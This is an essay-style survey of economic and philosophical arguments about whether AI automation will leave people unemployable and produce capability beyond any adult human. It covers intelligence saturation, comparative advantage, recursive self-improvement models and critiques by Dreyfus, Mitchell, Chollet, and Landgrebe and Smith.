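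The AI researcher Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu think the physical world is the main weak link. Their 2025 paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divides production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which includes everything people can do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought. AI could write better teaching materials, but somebody still has to deliver them and manage the class, so each further improvement in the materials helps less. Kording and Marinescu call this levelling-off "intelligence saturation".

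Saturation limits growth, but it doesn't necessarily protect wages. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise at first because AI makes the economy more productive. They later fall because workers who have lost intelligence tasks crowd into physical ones. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages keep rising as AI automates intelligence tasks, then level off. These results assume that robots replace people much more slowly than software does. Workers would also be worse off if customers came to accept virtual substitutes for physical services, such as a recorded course in place of a teacher.

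The best reply to the weak-links argument is that engineers may eventually automate every weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. What happens after that depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, output becomes infinite around 2060 and workers' share of income falls to zero. If 3 per cent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, and workers end up with nearly all the income.

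Economic data may give little warning of which of these futures is coming. In simulations where automation continues at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti found that the growth paths with and without a permanent human task are indistinguishable for 75 years. Critics dispute that pace. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Existing growth figures can't settle the dispute, because nobody has observed an economy whose machines could do most cognitive work.

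### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reason to think that people could still find work even if engineers automate every weak link and machines become better than people at everything. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* compares AGI's position to that of people among ants. A much more capable being might still gain from trading with a weaker one, because the time it spends on one task is time it can't spend on another.

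Suppose a computer can draft 100 contracts or mark 10 essays in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or mark one essay. The computer is better at both, but in the six minutes it takes to mark an essay, it could draft 10 contracts. The person gives up only one contract to mark an essay. If she marks it, the computer's owner gets 10 more contracts, and it would be worth paying her up to their value. Economists say that she has a comparative advantage in marking.

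The argument works only while computing power is scarce. If the owner has idle computers, six more minutes of computer time cost almost nothing, and he has no reason to hire her. Even when all the computers are busy, their rental price limits her pay. If a computer rents for $20 an hour, six minutes cost $2, so nobody will pay her more than $2 to mark an essay that takes her an hour.

Restrepo (2025) worked out the consequences of this in *We Won't be Missed*. He defines AGI in economic terms: computers can in principle do all useful work, including physical work, given enough computing power. He also assumes that computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing without end.

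Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning output can't keep growing unless the amount of this work also grows or its value rises without limit. He suggests it may include producing energy, moving goods, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. This may include the arts, hospitality, customer support and, he suggests, academic economics.

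Restrepo argues that comparative advantage can't reserve any of the bottleneck work for people. If only people repaired power lines, a fixed number of people could do only a fixed amount of repair work, while computing power and everything made with it kept growing. Eventually the lack of repairs would hold back the whole economy, and using some computing power for repairs would earn more than using it for anything else. People could still repair power lines, but machines would work beside them. Similarly, in trade theory with two goods, a very large country may produce both itself, and its costs then set the prices at which a small country trades.

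Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects this of most human work, because it isn't important enough to replace. His paper only raises the possibility that machines may never take over much of today's work, because so many people compete to do it that wages are too low to make replacing workers worthwhile.

In both kinds of work, the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker limits her wage. Restrepo defines this limit as the value of a unit of computing power multiplied by the number of units needed to reproduce the most computationally demanding work she can do. She earns this amount if machines also do that work, and less if they don't. In his model, the limit settles at a fixed level while total output grows with the stock of computers.

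As a result, labour's share of income in Restrepo's model tends to zero. The share can't exceed the computing power needed to reproduce all human work, divided by the sum of that figure and the economy's actual computing power. Restrepo illustrates the scale with estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion people would then perform roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸, compared with about 10²¹ for the world's computers, according to a 2023 estimate he cites. Computing power would have to double between 13 and 23 times to match people, at which point labour could receive at most half of all income. Restrepo also cites a possible long-run capacity of 10⁵⁴, which would leave workers with almost no share of income. These numbers are only illustrative, since a machine may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

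A wage limited in this way need not cover living costs. At $2 an hour, a person who works 2,000 hours a year earns $4,000. But Restrepo shows that, under his assumptions, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produce today, so in a competitive economy their combined pay can't fall below today's level. This result applies only to combined pay, so translators could lose most of their income while surgeons gained more than the translators lost.

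The result also requires that computing power and human skill be the only scarce resources. In practice, workers in a zone without AGI would also need farmland and energy, and would have to compete with data centre owners for both. Restrepo replies that AGI would help increase the supply of these resources, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. A rise in their total doesn't help a worker who owns no land and has to pay the higher rent.

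Comparative advantage is therefore a good argument that people could still find useful work after AGI, but a weak argument that the work would pay enough to live on.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change work slowly, even when it improves quickly in the laboratory. Narayanan told Persuasion that "normal" doesn't mean mundane, and that he expects AI to transform cognitive work on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolution. But he argues that such transformations happen in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and a few people try the products before organisations change how they work.

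Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate the gap between the last two stages. They show that 40 per cent of US adults use generative AI, but that people use it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about a quarter more done in the hours when they use AI. Such figures date quickly, but people who have tried an AI system may still be far from relying on one.

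Acemoglu, who developed the task model with Restrepo, also expects adoption to be slow. Business Today reported that he expects AI to automate about 5 per cent of jobs and add around 1.5 per cent to GDP over ten years. He called the jobs figure "no more than a guesstimate", based on what AI can do and how it might develop in the second half of the 2020s. He thinks most firms are still experimenting with AI and have yet to work out how to reorganise their teams around it. He also thinks many jobs require judgement and social skills that AI lacks, and that the limits of robotics will delay automation in manufacturing and construction.

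Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used similar methods but questioned some of his choices, and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first rate would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent and the second by about 7 per cent. Neither increase would come close to ending human work, but both forecasts cover only about a decade, so they can't show that human work would survive machines with general capability.

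Narayanan (2026) addressed that possibility more directly in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he gave to machine-learning researchers in Seoul on 9 July. He argued that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He considers his general framework correct unless some discontinuity occurs, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. He takes that prospect seriously but is not very worried about it. He expects future jobs to be radically different from today's.

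Slow adoption can matter a great deal for wages because it gives capital accumulation time to keep up with automation in the race that Korinek and Suh describe. But if there is a limit to how complex human work can get, slow adoption only postpones the fall in wages.

A more damaging objection is that adoption may not stay slow. An existing firm will take years to automate because it has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures, but a new firm can build itself around AI, as Martin Ford expects new industries to do. If the new firm is much cheaper, it can take the old firm's customers before the old firm has finished reorganising. Restrepo's model also includes a path where computing power is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as the technology allows. When firms on this path automate the last task that a group of workers can do, those workers' wages drop immediately to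 the cost of the computing power that replaces them. Laboratory advances could then cause sudden losses in one occupation after another, even if they never put everyone out of work at the same time.

Narayanan concedes a lot to those who expect machines to take over most tasks in the long run. In an interview passage quoted in Kling (2026), *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely enough. People will keep the "interstitial" work that lacks a specification, such as working out what to do next or handling something that has never happened before. He thinks they are very unlikely to hand this over, because nobody can foresee what might go wrong. Human work would then survive partly because people are cautious, and a firm whose competitors were less cautious might find it expensive to keep people in charge. It is also unclear how many people such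 work would employ. A law firm needs someone to notice that a client has asked for the wrong contract, but it may not need as many people for that as it once needed to draft contracts.

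## The case that automation leads to capability beyond any adult human

Machines that could take over new tasks as soon as they appear would need general capability. People who hold the beyond-human thesis expect task automation to produce that capability and then raise it beyond any adult's. They give three arguments. Automating a wide enough range of tasks may require a system with general skills (breadth). Many specialised systems may together surpass any one person, even if none of them is a general mind (accumulation). AI may also automate the research that produces better AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next (feedback).

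### Breadth

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Remote Labor Index* that AI may differ from the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the new jobs they retrained for. They argue that a system that automates all current remote work "without overfitting" probably has many of the same general cognitive skills as people, so it could also automate new jobs as they arise. Overfitting means doing well on familiar tasks for reasons that don't carry over to others, like a student who memorises the answers to last year's exam.

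The Remote Labor Index is a test of 240 freelance projects, ranging from game development and architecture to data analysis. The median project took a professional eleven and a half hours. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train their systems on them. If a system completed nearly all of these, general skills would be a better explanation than separate preparation for each one. The best system they tested in 2025 completed only 2.5 per cent, so for now this argument is hypothetical.

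The condition "without overfitting" matters because a company that wanted to sell automated remote work might train its system on thousands of examples from every existing occupation. The system could then do all current work and still fail at a new occupation. A better test would be a job that didn't exist when the engineers built the system. The projects also exclude work that requires dealing with a client or working on a team, so even a perfect score would leave some remote work untested.

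Breadth also doesn't fully establish capability beyond any adult human. People already do all current work, so a system that could do all of it too might surpass any adult on average across fields without surpassing the specialists in any one field.

### Accumulation

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that superhuman capability need not come from a single mind. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task. A city building a bridge might use one service to survey the river, another to design the structure, a third to test the design and a fourth to draft the contracts. None could do the others' work, but together they might produce a better bridge than any one engineer.

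An organisation also combines the work of specialists, but it can take on new kinds of work because its staff can learn how to do it or hire someone who already knows. A fixed collection of services couldn't do this, so it would lack general capability however many services it contained.

Drexler answers that the collection would include services for developing new services. When an unfamiliar task came up, these would gather data, train a new system and test it. If they did this quickly and without human help, the collection as a whole would have general capability, although none of its parts did. Engineers would also no longer have to build a new machine for every new occupation, which is a weakness of the scenario in which thousands of narrow machines leave most people without work.

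Accumulating services would lead to capability beyond any adult human only if the collection could itself select and combine services for unfamiliar problems, just as something would have to combine the separate machines for writing and judging. The accumulation argument therefore depends on automating much of what AI developers now do, which is also the basis of the feedback argument.

### Feedback

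I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition, with each new machine designing a better one.

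Good assumed a machine that already surpassed humans, so his argument can't show how automation would produce one. More recent models begin with AI that does only some of an AI researcher's tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Tom Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" framework as an early formal model of this kind. In Davidson's model, AI takes over more tasks, including AI research, as developers train it with more computing power and better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also explain that Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because better machines may not produce an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or if research needs something the machines can't supply.

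A simple model shows how strong the feedback has to be. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work that developers get from a given amount of computing power. If S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. Economists often describe research with a function like this one:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

Here dS/dt is the speed at which software improves and R is research effort. The return to effort, λ, is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, twice the effort gives about 1.5 times the progress. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate from a given effort by about 29 per cent.

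Now let people do part of the research and AI the rest. Human effort, H, stays fixed. AI effort rises in proportion to S, because better software gets more work out of the same computers. If f is the automated share of research, one simple way to combine the two is

R = H^(1 − f) × S^f

Putting this into the research function and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt) / S = H^(λ(1 − f)) × S^(fλ − β)

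Since H doesn't change, the growth rate is proportional to S^(fλ − β). Progress accelerates if fλ is greater than β, because the extra AI researchers more than offset the increasing difficulty of research. If the two are equal, software grows exponentially. If fλ is smaller, growth slows.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, progress accelerates only if f exceeds 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. Each doubling of S takes about 15 per cent longer than the last if AI does half of the research, and about 7 per cent less time if AI does all of it. Increasing f can itself make research faster, but that gain gradually fades if automation stops below 83 per cent.

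In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of model to estimate what would happen after full automation. They average existing estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The table compares their values with two sets with a lower λ.

| λ | β | Automated share needed for acceleration | Length of each doubling at full automation, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
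|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 83% | 93% | About 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 72% | 89% | About 3 years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 72% | 76% | About 1.5 years |

The last two rows have nearly the same ratio of λ to β, so they require the same automated share, but the predicted acceleration is twice as fast in one as in the other. The faster prediction depends on a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists introduced λ to represent the opposite effect, so a value this high may be an artefact of how researchers measured effort. The estimate of a year and a half therefore seems less reliable than the conclusion that progress would accelerate.

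The 83 per cent threshold also depends on an optimistic assumption in the formula for R, that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work fairly easily. If research tasks are complementary, like the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe, a fixed number of people doing even 1 per cent of the tasks would eventually hold back everything else. Acceleration could then last only if AI took over every essential task.

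At full automation, the model implies that S becomes infinite at a finite date. If each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take only about fifteen times as long as the first. Ord argues that this result comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. In practice a system needs time to build its successor, and S can become infinite only if this "generation time" shrinks towards zero. That is very unlikely, since training a leading system can take three months or more. But growth could still be extremely fast without becoming infinite. If efficiency squared with every three-month generation, it would go from 10 to 100 million in nine months.

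### From efficiency to general capability

The software level S measures efficiency, so linking it to general capability requires a further assumption. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, but the resulting model is no more capable than GPT-2. For this reason, Ord says the usual equations describe an "efficiency explosion" and nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He still considers the equations something of a lower bound, because automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

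Developers can use greater efficiency to run more copies of the same system, or to train a more capable system with the same computing power. Chan and colleagues consider both uses. For the second, they assume that research effort rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable". Effort could rise by less than this, or by more, since a slightly better researcher may solve a problem that many weaker ones cannot.

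The new ability might also be narrow. To accelerate AI research, a system needs to be good at improving AI, which is unusually easy to practise because the system can change a program, run it and measure whether it has become faster. Testing a new way of teaching children takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model ability at AI research separately from the broader abilities that matter to the economy, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats its measure of progress as a local measure of research capability, not a universal scale of intelligence.

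A system that became superb at AI research might overcome this limitation by finding ways to learn other subjects from much less data. That is the most plausible path from S to general capability, but the feedback formula doesn't establish it.

### Why human level need not be a stopping point

Even if automation produced only human-level capability at first, progress would probably not stop there, because human thought has limits that need not apply to software. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that a superhuman intellect might think faster than humans, think better than them, or consist of many minds working together.

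Speed is the simplest advantage. An AI system as good as a competent researcher but fifty times as fast could do ten years of thinking in about ten weeks. It would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a clinical trial to finish, so the advantage would be greatest in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

The ability to copy AI systems may matter more. Raising and educating each scientist takes about twenty-five years, but once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as their computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of AI research tests, systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. On these figures, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes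 that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's do.

If one copy of an AI system learned something useful, developers could also add it to the other copies, whereas a physicist can't transfer her training to a lawyer. A single system could then combine the knowledge of every profession, and might solve a medical problem with an engineering method that no doctor had come across.

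More thinking may not amount to better thinking. A million mediocre mathematicians might work for a thousand years without having the idea that one great mathematician has in an afternoon. Speed and copying would let AI get more done than any person, but only Bostrom's third form, better thinking, would ensure that it could also solve problems beyond any person's understanding. Chess programs show that machines can keep improving after they overtake the best human player, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which let programs learn without human examples. As Chan and colleagues point out, people may struggle to provide useful examples for superhuman systems, and subjects such as biology may need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

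### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that feedback would make AI much more capable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The philosopher David Chalmers takes this to mean a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Thorstad argues that this claim needs extraordinary evidence because rapid growth usually levels off.

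This claim is much stronger than the beyond-human thesis, under which AI must surpass any adult, but not by a huge margin or by any particular date. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. His objections could therefore refute the claim of an explosion without refuting the thesis.

Thorstad's first objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove the problem, since the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find.

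This is a strong objection to earlier arguments for an explosion. Chalmers suggested that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and gave the example of Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that one success from the early days of computing, when many easy ideas were still available, is weak evidence about later progress. Many people may also have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers. Bostrom illustrated an explosion by supposing that computers had doubled in power every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, but the research needed for a doubling grew about eighteenfold over time.

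The feedback model is less vulnerable because it includes the growing difficulty of research as β. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors by employing more researchers. In the feedback model, better software supplies the extra researchers, so the outcome depends on whether their number grows fast enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share their results.

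Historical data slightly favour the view that the number would grow fast enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares improvements in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers, and concludes that software has probably improved faster. Chan and colleagues use estimates that put the ratio of λ to β between 1.2 and 1.9, and any ratio above 1 implies acceleration at full automation. In two of the three fields, however, the range of uncertainty extends below 1. Computing power was also growing rapidly at the same time, so these estimates may attribute progress to better software when it depended on more computing power.

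Thorstad also applies a version of the weak-links argument to self-improving AI, arguing that a single bottleneck could hold everything back. One possible bottleneck is the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that a software-only explosion would probably be impossible if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, because researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve some algorithms much more than others, which could produce a temporary spurt of growth. An algorithm that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for instance, can become at most twice as fast.

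One reply is that AI might remove each bottleneck in turn. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when AI does all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulation doesn't show that automation will advance that fast, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. But bottlenecks mainly affect when AI would surpass people, because even if research could never go more than ten times faster than today, AI would still make a decade's progress each year.

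Physical limits could eventually stop improvement, but there is no reason to think that evolution reached the highest level of cognition possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought with very little energy. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more of them together risks overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He is surely right that growth must end somewhere, but Ord points out that it could be explosive across a very large range of capability before levelling off.

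Progress can also come from sources other than smaller transistors. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective odds that each of three kinds of feedback could sustain acceleration without the others: about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. Producing more chips has the best odds but is probably the slowest of the three, because chip factories take years to build.

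The last objection is that better hardware may bring diminishing returns in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

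However, whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, an advantage of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating its original version multiply by ten each time. Linear gains in Elo took chess programs past every human player. Similar gains could do the same for general capability if the underlying improvements continued for long enough.

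The objection does make an explosion less dramatic. Suppose that each doubling of S adds one point of general capability. At the current pace that Chan and colleagues assume, AI would gain a point every 4.5 months. In their calculation, progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which take about seventeen months. AI would then have gained 8.5 points, which would have taken just over three years without acceleration. Nobody knows whether that much progress would turn an automated AI researcher into a mind beyond any adult's. If it didn't, the next 8.5 points would take less than four months, as long as no bottleneck slowed progress.

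## The objection that doing tasks is not general capability

Arguments for both theses go in five steps from tasks that machines already perform to claims about minds or livelihoods. Critics say this reasoning fails, but they disagree about where, and most attack only one or two of the steps.

| Step | What it would mean at the law firm | Thesis that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| From many tasks to all tasks | A system that drafts and translates contracts will in time do everything the lawyers do | Both |
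| From known tasks to new ones | It will also handle a kind of case that nobody prepared it for | Both |
| From performance to ability | It produces good legal work because it can reason about law | Beyond-human |
| From human level to beyond it | Its successors will surpass every lawyer, and every other adult | Beyond-human |
| From capability to unemployment | The firm, and nearly every other employer, will stop paying people a living wage | Unemployability |

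The feedback argument partly avoids the assumption that AI can automate all tasks, since AI would at first need to automate only AI research. But it still requires a reason to think that automating AI research would lead to AI that can do everything else.

Someone could find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion, because the beyond-human thesis depends on four of the steps all being right. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be about 41 per cent.

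### From many tasks to all tasks

In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, which replaced words and phrases with their counterparts in another language. Early progress in machine translation was so quick that many researchers thought a working system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, later called this an illusion. He wrote that researchers had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones", and that the few that remained were very hard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes this verdict and calls translation the field's "most unequivocal failure". By then five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it.

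Counting automated tasks can greatly overstate progress. Suppose a job has twenty tasks, and each takes twice as much research to automate as the one before. When engineers have automated the first ten, they have finished half the tasks but only about a thousandth of the research.

Bar-Hillel called the mistake the first-step fallacy, and Dreyfus took up the idea. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold. Physicists eventually made gold from lead, but they did it by changing the nucleus of the atom. The alchemy comparison therefore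 shows that an early success is weak evidence that the same method will reach the goal, but it leaves open whether the goal is possible.

Dreyfus also expected the remaining problems to be different in kind. He thought digital computers could master rote association and simple formal systems, such as noughts and crosses, where a program can calculate everything that matters. Chess has too many possible positions for that. Everyday language has no complete set of rules, so a person has to tolerate ambiguity and work out what is relevant before starting on the problem. Dreyfus believed only a very different sort of computer could do this. The evidence in 1965 supported him. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program Simon had helped to write.

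Defenders of AI reply that machines keep passing the critics' tests. Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat Kasparov, though thirty years after Simon's deadline. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, also run on digital computers and handle ordinary ambiguous English well. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Growing effort can also offset growing difficulty, as it did in chip making.

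Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of digital computers, but he can be partly defended. Researchers spent decades trying to write down the rules, an approach he had criticised, before language models succeeded by learning from enormous numbers of examples. Dreyfus had observed that people usually learn informal skills from examples too.

Machines may also have passed each test through a separate effort instead of a single growing ability. Mitchell warns against judging an ability by the name of a test. By 2021 machines had outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", and newspapers reported that computers were better readers than humans. But some of these machines had used statistical patterns that gave away the answers, so their scores were weak evidence of how well they would read anything else.

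The first-step objection is therefore a good reason not to infer full automation from early successes alone, but it is not evidence that AI will remain unable to do any particular task.

### From known tasks to new ones

Suppose engineers store the right response to each of 1,000 tasks in a lookup table. A machine that finds each task in the table and prints the response would score 1,000 out of 1,000, better than any person would. But it could do nothing with a task that isn't in the table. If the engineers expanded the table to a million entries, the machine would still fail at any task they had left out.

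Mitchell calls it a fallacy to think that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any advance in a narrow area brings general AI closer. People described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward general AI. Her evidence is that machines often fail to apply what they learn to new contexts. People can normally do this, whereas machine learning researchers have a subfield devoted to getting machines to do it.

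The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure of intelligence that gives the lookup table no credit. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. Leaving out the details, the measure has this form, averaged over a range of tasks:

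intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is zero if the system faces only situations that its makers have already covered, so the lookup table scores zero however many tasks it performs. If two systems start with the same slight knowledge of card games and learn an unfamiliar game equally well, one after playing it 10 times and the other after 10,000, the faster learner scores up to a thousand times as high.

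*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that, on this view, a system can carry out a complex skill without being particularly intelligent. It also treats generality as a matter of degree, since a more efficient learner can acquire a wider range of skills. This suggests, in partial answer to Mitchell, that there may be a continuum between narrow and general intelligence, but that a machine would move along it by learning more efficiently, which it can do without performing more tasks.

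The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though one speaker finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises the harder case of one system that performs extremely well on a single problem and another that performs well on many. Scoring both on a single scale requires deciding how much breadth is worth compared with depth, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

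Employers have little reason to value efficient learning for its own sake. A system that needed a million examples to learn to draft leases could still take that work from lawyers. Efficient learning matters to the unemployability thesis because new kinds of work start with few examples. A system that needs many examples would leave those tasks to people for longer, which would keep q (the share of new tasks that machines take on arrival) low.

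Language models are the best evidence against the comparison with a lookup table. A single model can draft a lease, translate it, write a program to file it, and follow instructions that nobody has written before. No table could do this, because it would need a stored response to every possible instruction. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of twenty words, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Even if most of these strings are nonsense, too many make sense for anyone to store a response to each. Mitchell wrote in 2021, before systems like ChatGPT were in wide use, so her examples of narrow machines understate how broad a single system can now be.

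Doing many kinds of tasks doesn't show how well a model would handle unfamiliar ones, because its training data include examples of most existing kinds of work. Chollet warned that unlimited experience could make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks but leave it with almost no ability to generalise. To test for this ability, researchers have to set tasks unlike the training data, as Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles attempt to do, or examine whether skill at one task predicts skill at others.

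### Whether new situations are beyond mathematics

In its most extreme form, the objection is that machines will never deal with new situations as people do. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI, which they understand in terms of cognitive abilities, is mathematically impossible. Even Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, declared only that the attempt to produce general intelligence had failed, and added that this did not make it impossible.

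Landgrebe and Smith believe the mind is entirely physical. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, which keeps changing and depends heavily on context. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, so they conclude that no computer can reproduce the intelligent behaviour these systems generate.

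The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player has about as many bad rounds as good ones, and one of each leaves her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If she starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the typical outcome is about 52 cents, while the average outcome is about $13,150 because a few extremely lucky players raise it.

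Machine learning has a similar weakness when the world changes. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 1 per cent of 10,000 past contracts that its developers held back from training. It should make mistakes in about 1 per cent of future contracts if they come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of contract turn up equally often. If parliament rewrites contract law, the old error rate is no longer a reliable guide. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always changes in this way, so good results on past data can never guarantee good results in future.

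Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine has no mathematical guarantee of handling changes it wasn't trained for, but it can succeed without one. A lawyer who trained under the old law has no such guarantee when the law changes, and she usually copes. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond well to such changes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. So at least one kind of physical system can do it, and they need to explain why no computer could.

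Some physicalists reply that a computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system, including a brain, which is known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Landgrebe and Smith call this a conjecture and add that a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but AI developers are trying to do something else. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), who are themselves sceptical of superintelligence, point out in *AI Dangers* that engineers built jets without making them fly like birds. Landgrebe and Smith seem to assume that a machine can behave intelligently only by modelling the whole human system, but they would have to show this to establish impossibility.

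Defenders of neural networks often cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this does not show that training will find the right network, or that intelligence is a fixed function. The theorem rules out one possible obstacle to AGI but does not show that developers can overcome the others.

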